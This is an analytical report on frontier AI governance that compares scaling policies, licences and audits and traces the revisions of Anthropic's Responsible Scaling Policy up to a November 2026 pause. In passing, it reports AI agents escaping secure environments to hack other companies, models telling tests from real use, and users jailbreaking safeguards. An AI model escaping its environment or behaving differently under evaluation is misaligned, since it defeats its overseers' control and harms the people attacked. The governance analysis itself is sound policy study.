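# Voluntary scaling policies, licensing and mandatory audits for frontier AI compared

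## Scaling policies, licences and audits: what each one is

Scaling policies, licences and mandatory audits are three ways of controlling the most capable AI models. A scaling policy is a document in which an AI company states which abilities would be dangerous in a model and what safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches them. A licence is government permission that a company must have before it trains or releases a model. A mandatory audit is a legally required examination by an independent party against a stated standard. Companies and governments have proposed all three and tried some of them, often in combination.

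### Frontier models and their risks

All three concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, though exact definitions differ. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model by danger, as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the checks the paper proposes come before anyone knows what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under that definition, a model stops being a frontier model once it falls more than a year behind, even if it is as dangerous as before.

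Developers have tested most visibly for the risk that their models will help people make weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence up to December 2025, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is uncertain how much this raises the real danger, since an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and studies of how much models help people with the practical work have had mixed results. Some people do seem to be trying to get such help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had stopped efforts to use them for cyberattacks and for research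 that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose models in their operations. AI also helps defenders find and patch vulnerabilities first, so nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more.

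Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. By August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. These incidents fell far short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but they meant the risk was no longer purely theoretical. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) lists the "loss-of-control incidents" of the preceding six months among the once-hypothetical risks that are now concrete.

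### Why check before release

For most products, a government can wait for harm and then punish the maker, but Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this works badly for frontier AI. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. Second, users find ways around the safeguards on a released model. Third, models spread, and nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once strangers have copies. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted its weights on public websites within a week.

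This is a good argument for checking early, though it does not show that early checks work. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. Users have also got more out of released models than the developers expected, which no laboratory test would have revealed. Release may also be too late for the check. A rule that applies only then does not cover the 2026 break-ins, which began inside the companies, or the theft of a model before its developer sells it to anyone.

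### Training thresholds in FLOP

A law also needs a way to identify the models it applies to, usually by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, roughly a thousand such chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

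Training compute is attractive as a measure mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it, and small firms fall below the threshold because large amounts of compute are expensive. But it is a crude guide to danger. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, and to choose safeguards based on tests of what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards, and adds a third kind, set directly on the estimated risk of harm.

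One difficulty that has grown since those papers appeared is deciding which computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first large training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. But Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work done after that run and from extra computation while the model is in use, which a count of the first run does not include.

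The other difficulty is the number of models above a fixed line. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in a list that stops around mid-2025, plus 22 more that it could not confidently place below the line. Where developers disclosed too little, it estimated training compute from test scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore often do not know which models a compute rule covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number above 10²⁵ FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assumes that governments will raise the threshold so that it still covers only a few systems. Heim and Koessler are less sure that it should rise, because more efficient training methods let developers reach the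 same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it.

### The three instruments

The fullest early account of scaling policies is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, from September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic uses the same phrase as the title of its own policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy or RSP; other companies tend to call theirs frontier safety frameworks. In METR's scheme a good policy has five parts:

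- limits, the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- protections, the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warning signs;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can verify that the developer does what it promised.

The core of such a policy is the if-then commitment. METR says that if a model could walk a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon, the developer must be able to stop every user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, and must also secure the weights against theft. If it cannot stop users from getting the help, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until its security improves. METR also allowed an exception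 for a developer that thought its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. That developer might continue scaling in some circumstances, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Under licensing, a government decides whether a company may develop or deploy a model. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new medicine, from a licence to develop one at all. A development licence is rarer in other industries, but it covers the risks of theft and internal use, which a deployment licence misses. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they worried that it could burden new entrants and that regulators might know less than the firms they regulate.

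An audit supplies information. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor relies on deep access to non-public information. They want outsiders to do this work because a developer racing to release a model has a conflict of interest when it also judges whether the model is safe enough. An audit is mandatory only if the law requires it. If the developer could have declined the examination, "outside review" is a better name, even if the reviewers do the same work.

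| | Scaling policy | Licence | Mandatory audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The developer | The government | The government, or a standards body that it recognises |
| Who checks? | The developer, sometimes with reviewers it invites | The licensing authority | An independent auditor |
| Who can stop a model? | The developer | The authority, by refusing or revoking the licence | Nobody through the audit alone; a regulator or court may act on the findings |
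| What does a breach cost? | Reputation and business | The right to train or sell the model | Whatever penalty the law attaches, plus the damage from a bad report |

In practice, rules combine these types. A legislature can require developers to publish and follow a scaling policy. A licensing authority can demand an audit before deciding whether to grant a licence. Anderljung and colleagues also describe a supervisory authority that issues no licences but can investigate, publicise breaches and impose fines afterwards, and most combinations need such a body. Microsoft now asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to the company's own evaluation and independent assessment. METR regarded scaling policies as a first step and a testing ground for later rules, not as a substitute for regulation.

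### Enforceability, coverage and incentives

We can compare these arrangements on three measures. The first is enforceability, which is whether someone other than the developer can detect a breach and penalise it. Scaling policies have been weak on enforceability so far. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a policy in 2025, but find few external assessments of compliance and no standardised external audits.

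A rule's coverage is the set of developers, models and stages (training, internal use, release) it applies to. Gaps in coverage also affect the firms that are covered, because a careful developer bears costs that an uncovered rival avoids.

A rule's incentives are the actions it makes profitable for developers, auditors or officials, including evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how the EU's AI Act gives firms a reason to avoid as much of it as they can, because compliance is costly, and a reason to follow its letter, because the fines are heavy. Firms are therefore likely to comply with the Act's wording in ways that defeat its purpose.

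### A simple model of compliance

A formula helps to show how the instruments differ, so long as one remembers how much it leaves out. A developer complies when

C < p × (F + R)

where C is the cost of complying, including any delay to a product; p is the chance that a breach is found and acted on; F is the penalty; and R is the commercial and reputational loss. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) credits the underlying idea to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 formalised the view that people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it.

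*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the same sum for an Indian firm under data protection law, using illustrative figures in crore (tens of millions of rupees). Complying costs 10 a year, the fine is 250 and the reputational loss is 100. With a 15% chance that a breach both occurs and leads to punishment, not complying costs 0.15 × 350 = 52.5 on average, about five times as much as complying. Complying is cheaper whenever that chance is above 10 ÷ 350, or about 3%. Without the fine, the break-even chance rises to 10 ÷ 100, or 10%.

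A developer with only a scaling policy is in that last position. F is zero, so everything depends on R, that is, on whether customers, staff and investors find out about a breach and care. The developer can also amend the policy so that its conduct no longer breaches it.

An audit raises p by an amount that depends on what the auditor may see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which the lower ones rely heavily on information from the company and the two highest are not yet feasible. A larger p achieves little if F and R are both small, which is why Brundage and colleagues insist that audits need standards backed by strong incentives.

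Under licensing, F becomes the loss of the right to sell, which probably outweighs any fine for a company that depends on a few models for its income. Enforcement is helped by the fact that a company cannot hide a public launch without a licence, although it could still hide misleading the licensing authority or misusing a model internally. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of competing AI companies and their regulators, shows that lenient punishment is enough where detection is likely, but that punishment has to be stronger where detection is unlikely. However, officials may hesitate to use a penalty that would ruin a firm, and then p falls again.

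The formula treats C as fixed, but a developer loses most from a pause when a rival is about to release something better. It also assumes that people see a penalty as a deterrent. In Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, a fine for collecting children late led more parents to arrive late, because they treated it as the price of permission. A rich developer could treat a modest fine the same way.

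Of the three instruments, only the scaling policy was new to the AI debate in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues cite a US poll from January 2022 in which 52% already supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. In July 2023, two months after a US Senate hearing at which licensing came up, they applied such ideas to frontier models. They compared self-regulation, enforcement by a supervisory authority and licences, and suggested audits as a way for regulators to learn what happens inside the companies. That September, METR set out the idea of scaling policies and Anthropic published the first one.

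## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and the current version, 3.4, no longer contains that commitment. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the commitment, so the revisions are useful evidence of whether a company will stick to a voluntary scaling policy when doing so becomes hard.

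### How the first version worked

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, including Claude, which could produce some dangerous information, but not reliably enough or far enough beyond what a search engine offered to matter much. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed a low level of ability to act on their own. Each level had its own security measures against theft of the model weights and deployment measures against misuse. Anthropic (2026) explains that it deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several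 generations away.

The company was to test its models every three months and whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to include a buffer, so that a model would fail while it was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the dangerous level. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model that passed one test could not, on paper, cross the threshold before the next. The scheme relied on measuring how far a model was from danger, which Anthropic soon found it could not do with any confidence.

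*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a commitment by Anthropic to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. A pause would therefore normally follow if safety work fell behind, without anyone having to judge at the time that it was a good idea.

The policy included an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

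Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a much wider exception, in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult anyone first. This exception was far more likely to apply than one for a rogue state on the brink of destroying the world, because rivals with comparable models and weaker safeguards are normal in a competitive industry. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible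 Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated it, so a reader who stopped at the summary would have thought the promise firmer than it was.

### The argument in 2023

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had started METR, agreed with METR that scaling policies were a first step toward regulation. He thought that a good policy could greatly reduce the risk, and that even a preliminary one like Anthropic's made protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely if those measures were late. But he did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, because not every developer would adopt one, oversight would be poor, and the public was entitled to more safety than companies would choose to provide. He would have had serious reservations about such policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

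Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would have paused AI development immediately if it had been up to him, but he saw scaling policies as a good compromise with people who were less worried. Someone who doubts that dangerous models are coming can still agree to stop if one arrives. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, which is a reason to read his endorsement with some care, though it does not affect whether his argument is sound.

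Anthropic's hopes were similar but more commercial. It expected the policy to force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and rivals to copy the policy in what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this works. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one of the few concrete accounts of how reputation might discipline a developer, although Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some applicants name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection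 is that a company racing to build the best model in order to set an example also draws its rivals into that race.

Critics in 2023 made two main complaints. Siméon Campos, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), compared the policies with established practice in other industries, where a firm first states how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate and then shows that it is below that limit. Anthropic promised to keep risk "acceptable" without saying how much risk that allowed. Campos also objected to the name, because it implied that the scaling was responsible before anyone had shown this. The second complaint came from campaigners for an immediate halt, who worried that companies would use the policies to forestall legislation, since a minister who is shown a sensible industry plan has less reason to legislate.

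Events have supported Campos fairly well, since much of the policy's later history concerns thresholds that Anthropic could not measure or define. The charge of forestalling law is harder to settle. GovAI credits frameworks of this kind with serving as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, so they did not prevent all regulation. But Anthropic reports that government action has been slow and that safety has gained little traction at the federal level. Legislators might have asked for more if they had not had a ready-made voluntary model to write into law, but nobody can test this.

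### Lapses and loosened rules, 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic replaced the first version of the policy in October 2024, it reviewed its compliance with that version. It disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also changed its autonomy tests without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques (ways of getting a model to perform at its best), such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

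The missing elicitation techniques matter much more than the three days, because a dangerous model can appear safe if a test fails to draw out its full ability. Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely and judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. This may well be right, but the company was judging its own conduct. It deserves credit for volunteering the information, and the episode also shows how enforcement worked. The public learned of the breaches because Anthropic chose to publish them, and there was no penalty.

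In several cases, Anthropic's remedy was to change the rule. Version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not support so precise a number. Both reasons are sensible, and Anthropic said openly that it had learned to make the policy more flexible. Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, whereas previously the model only had to stay below the line on tests chosen in advance. The company also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

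Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped another of the original commitments, which was to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic considered this needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change allowed Anthropic to move to ASL-3 before settling how it would recognise ASL-4, and it moved to ASL-3 less than two months later.

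On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had never required Anthropic to protect against what it called highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders (roughly, skilled employees working for a foreign government). The new version also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop them from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

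Anthropic justifies the change in the current policy's changelog. It argues that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model. They are more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on any question, than through theft, and few employees are capable of stealing a model. But one theft could be enough, because a thief who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic may still be right that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft. However, it made the change just before it had to meet the standard, when outsiders have most reason to suspect that a company is fitting the rule to what it can already do.

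The activation was an achievement for the policy. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. To meet the deployment standard, it built classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy gave it the incentive to develop the classifiers, and that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost to the business.

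### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Although it judged the model to be below the threshold, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. On 24 February, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

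Anthropic gave several reasons, one of which was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert governments and rivals to a danger, but it could not raise much of an alarm when it was unsure whether it had crossed one.

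Another reason was that no single firm could build the safeguards the higher levels would need. The company cites the research institute RAND, whose highest security standard, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. RAND says SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Under the old policy, a developer that reached a level with such a requirement would have had to stop and wait for a government that Anthropic considered more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

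Competition was the main reason for the change in the policy's structure. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others press on without strong mitigations, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. One company's pause might not lower the total risk, which is what matters to society. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even though it says this situation "has not yet arisen", only that it looks likely enough to prepare for.

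Another argument for the change concerns honesty. Under the old rules, the company that decided whether a threshold had been crossed was also the one that would lose most from declaring it. The more a pause would hurt the company, the stronger its temptation to run one more test or find the evidence inconclusive, and the tests were ambiguous enough that it could easily do so in good faith. Anthropic's record only partly fits this worry. In May 2025 it resolved its doubt in favour of caution, but the safeguards were then within its means. In February 2026, facing safeguards that might be impossible, it resolved its doubt the other way and then rewrote the rule. Anthropic also says it rejected the option of defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have kept the promise in name only and was arguably more dishonest than changing the rule.

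Version 3.0 divided the old obligations into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it lists both for each threshold. One threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy proposals with governments. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, which would probably require security near RAND's SL4. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations where they go beyond its own plans, saying that it "cannot commit to following them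 unilaterally."

In exchange, the company committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and the most dangerous ones it uses internally. The report must set out the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to a danger others have already created, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it. Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public mission, and the trust can elect directors. The reports can be very detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models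 are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding, and it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system meant to find at least as many ways around its biological weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Such a target can motivate staff, as the old requirements did, but unlike those requirements, it does not oblige the company to stop anything if it is missed.

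A commitment to delay remains in an appendix, for two situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic makes no such promise for when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage and when the original policy would have been tested.

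Anthropic broke its promise if, as it says, the earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. This is a serious charge because employees, customers and legislators had two and a half years to rely on the commitment. A defender could reply that version 2.0 already contained the footnote about careless rivals, and that the company had always said the policy would change. But this defence implies that the commitment had been weaker than its opening sentence for more than a year before Anthropic announced it was dropping it. GovAI's verdict on version 3.0 was mixed, which seems fair. Anthropic is more candid about risk in the new policy and gives outsiders more to read, but it commits to less that they can hold it to.

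### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic then revised the policy four times in under five months. Most of its effort went into the threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to identify when AI systems are improving their successors so fast that every other danger arrives sooner.

A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due in large part to automation. Version 3.0 had left it unclear whether that meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress itself, and version 3.1, of 2 April, settled on progress. Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation and their methods become 3 times as efficient, so that effective compute grows by a factor of

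3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the rate means doing two years' work in one, and growth multiplies from year to year, so effective compute would have to grow by

9 × 9 = 81.

Researchers getting twice as much done would not be enough, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised both the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

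In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic revisited the threshold for AI research and decided that it would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend should be expected to continue rather than accelerate. This is consistent with a threshold for runaway improvement. It also means that a company whose research depends heavily on its own models could stay below the threshold for as long as something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down.

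The other changes in version 3.4 concerned access to the Risk Report. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the complete report. Under the new version, at least 200 employees would be entitled to it, and the rest would get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic also had to disclose each redaction in the public version, which it said it was already doing.

Some provisions give outsiders or employees a role in oversight. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and its redactions keep readers from judging the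 risk. (A separate document covers Anthropic's duties under state laws such as California's.) The board can change all of these provisions after consulting the trust, as it did four times that spring and summer.

### The threshold and the share offering

The automated research threshold became important in the autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to investors. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By the 10 November amendment, it had determined that the threshold was met.

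Anthropic's basis for this was unusual, since it said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Its assessment dated one day earlier had found, with some uncertainty, that its latest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on an expected doubling. Acting on expectations makes sense here, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and a developer that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast because, as Zinner notes, the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Past acceleration was also in dispute. METR, which had read the unredacted August report, calculated that the report's figures implied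 acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarizes, in Swedish, a Financial Times report from just before the share offering that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report probably refers to the determination in the prospectus, in which case "activated" may overstate what happened. Crossing this threshold triggers the plans Anthropic has attached to it, such as logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for sabotage by people or AI systems, running ambitious security research, and systematically testing its models' alignment. Crossing it does not stop training unless one of the two situations in the appendix applies.

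The best evidence so far for defenders of version 3.0 is that Anthropic declared it had reached the most alarming threshold in its policy nine months after removing the automatic pause, on evidence it could easily have called inconclusive. It might have been slower to say so if the declaration had shut down its research. But Anthropic made the disclosure in a securities filing, where misleading investors about a material risk can bring lawsuits and penalties, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Ordinary investor protection law may have done more than the scaling policy to bring about the disclosure.

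The offering took place on 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it raised more than $81 billion and initially valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, making it the largest such sale on record. The day before, their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had published a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. On the day of the offering, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, condemned the company on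 the same ground.

This is the kind of reputational damage that supporters of scaling policies had counted on. It came from people whose approval Anthropic had sought, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. It did not prevent the largest share sale in history. The critics mostly objected to the race itself, and would presumably have done so even if Anthropic had followed its policy exactly.

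### The pause of 30 November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer and preventing risks needed time to catch up. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the real question was who should do the pacing. He thought an industry racing for customers and investors should not be left to police itself, and pointed out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and about to go public.

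On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei published his second essay and announced several measures. They apply to different stages of a model's lifecycle, though news reports tended to describe them as a single six-week pause.

| Stage | What Anthropic did | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Moved the start from November to January | At least six weeks; longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
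| General release of new frontier models | Stopped it, which pushed back some launches | Until the classifiers against misuse are good enough |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it | During further testing and work on monitoring and controls |
| Using a new model to improve later ones | Began a trial of a waiting period | 14 days for each model |

The six-week delay applies to training, as *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Nolan and Gangwar, 2026) reports. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies it to the release, but the passage it quotes from Amodei gives no end date for the release pause. In that passage, Amodei wrote that the classifiers had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*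 (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That wording leaves existing models on sale and seems to permit a restricted release of a new model to chosen customers.

These measures are broader than one might expect from the earlier policy, because they cover training and internal use as well as sales. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff onto alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The waiting period is the most modest measure. Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, but Anthropic is trying out a wait of less than 15 days.

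As far as the evidence goes, the policy did not require any of these measures. Version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have their risks contained. Neither Nolan nor Johnson reports that the company invoked either condition, and Amodei calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral", first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. According to Nolan, he also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. The release pause has some basis in the policy, in which Anthropic says it expects to keep its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse strong enough. But Anthropic describes this as a plan and does not say that it will withhold a model if the plan fails. Management chose to pause, which version 3.1 had explicitly left it free to do in April. The government did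 not order the pause, whereas in June US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The release pause closely resembles what the 2023 policy would have required: Anthropic held back more capable models because a set of safeguards was not ready. Any prediction that the company would never pause again once it was free not to was wrong. But the old rule would have applied whether or not a pause suited the company, and it is hard to know how much this one cost. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have approved of the caution or taken it as a sign that the next model was very powerful, and one morning's trading in a newly listed company is too little evidence to tell which. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. He supports much of the legislation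 that Amodei now proposes, under which the company would no longer decide alone whether to pause.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was dissatisfied in January, but he gave no test that an outsider could use to decide whether it should be dissatisfied. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after the essay, and version 3.4 was still current. For now, the company can therefore resume releases whenever its management judges the classifiers good enough, without amending or breaching the policy.

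## Other developers' safety policies and how well they kept voluntary promises

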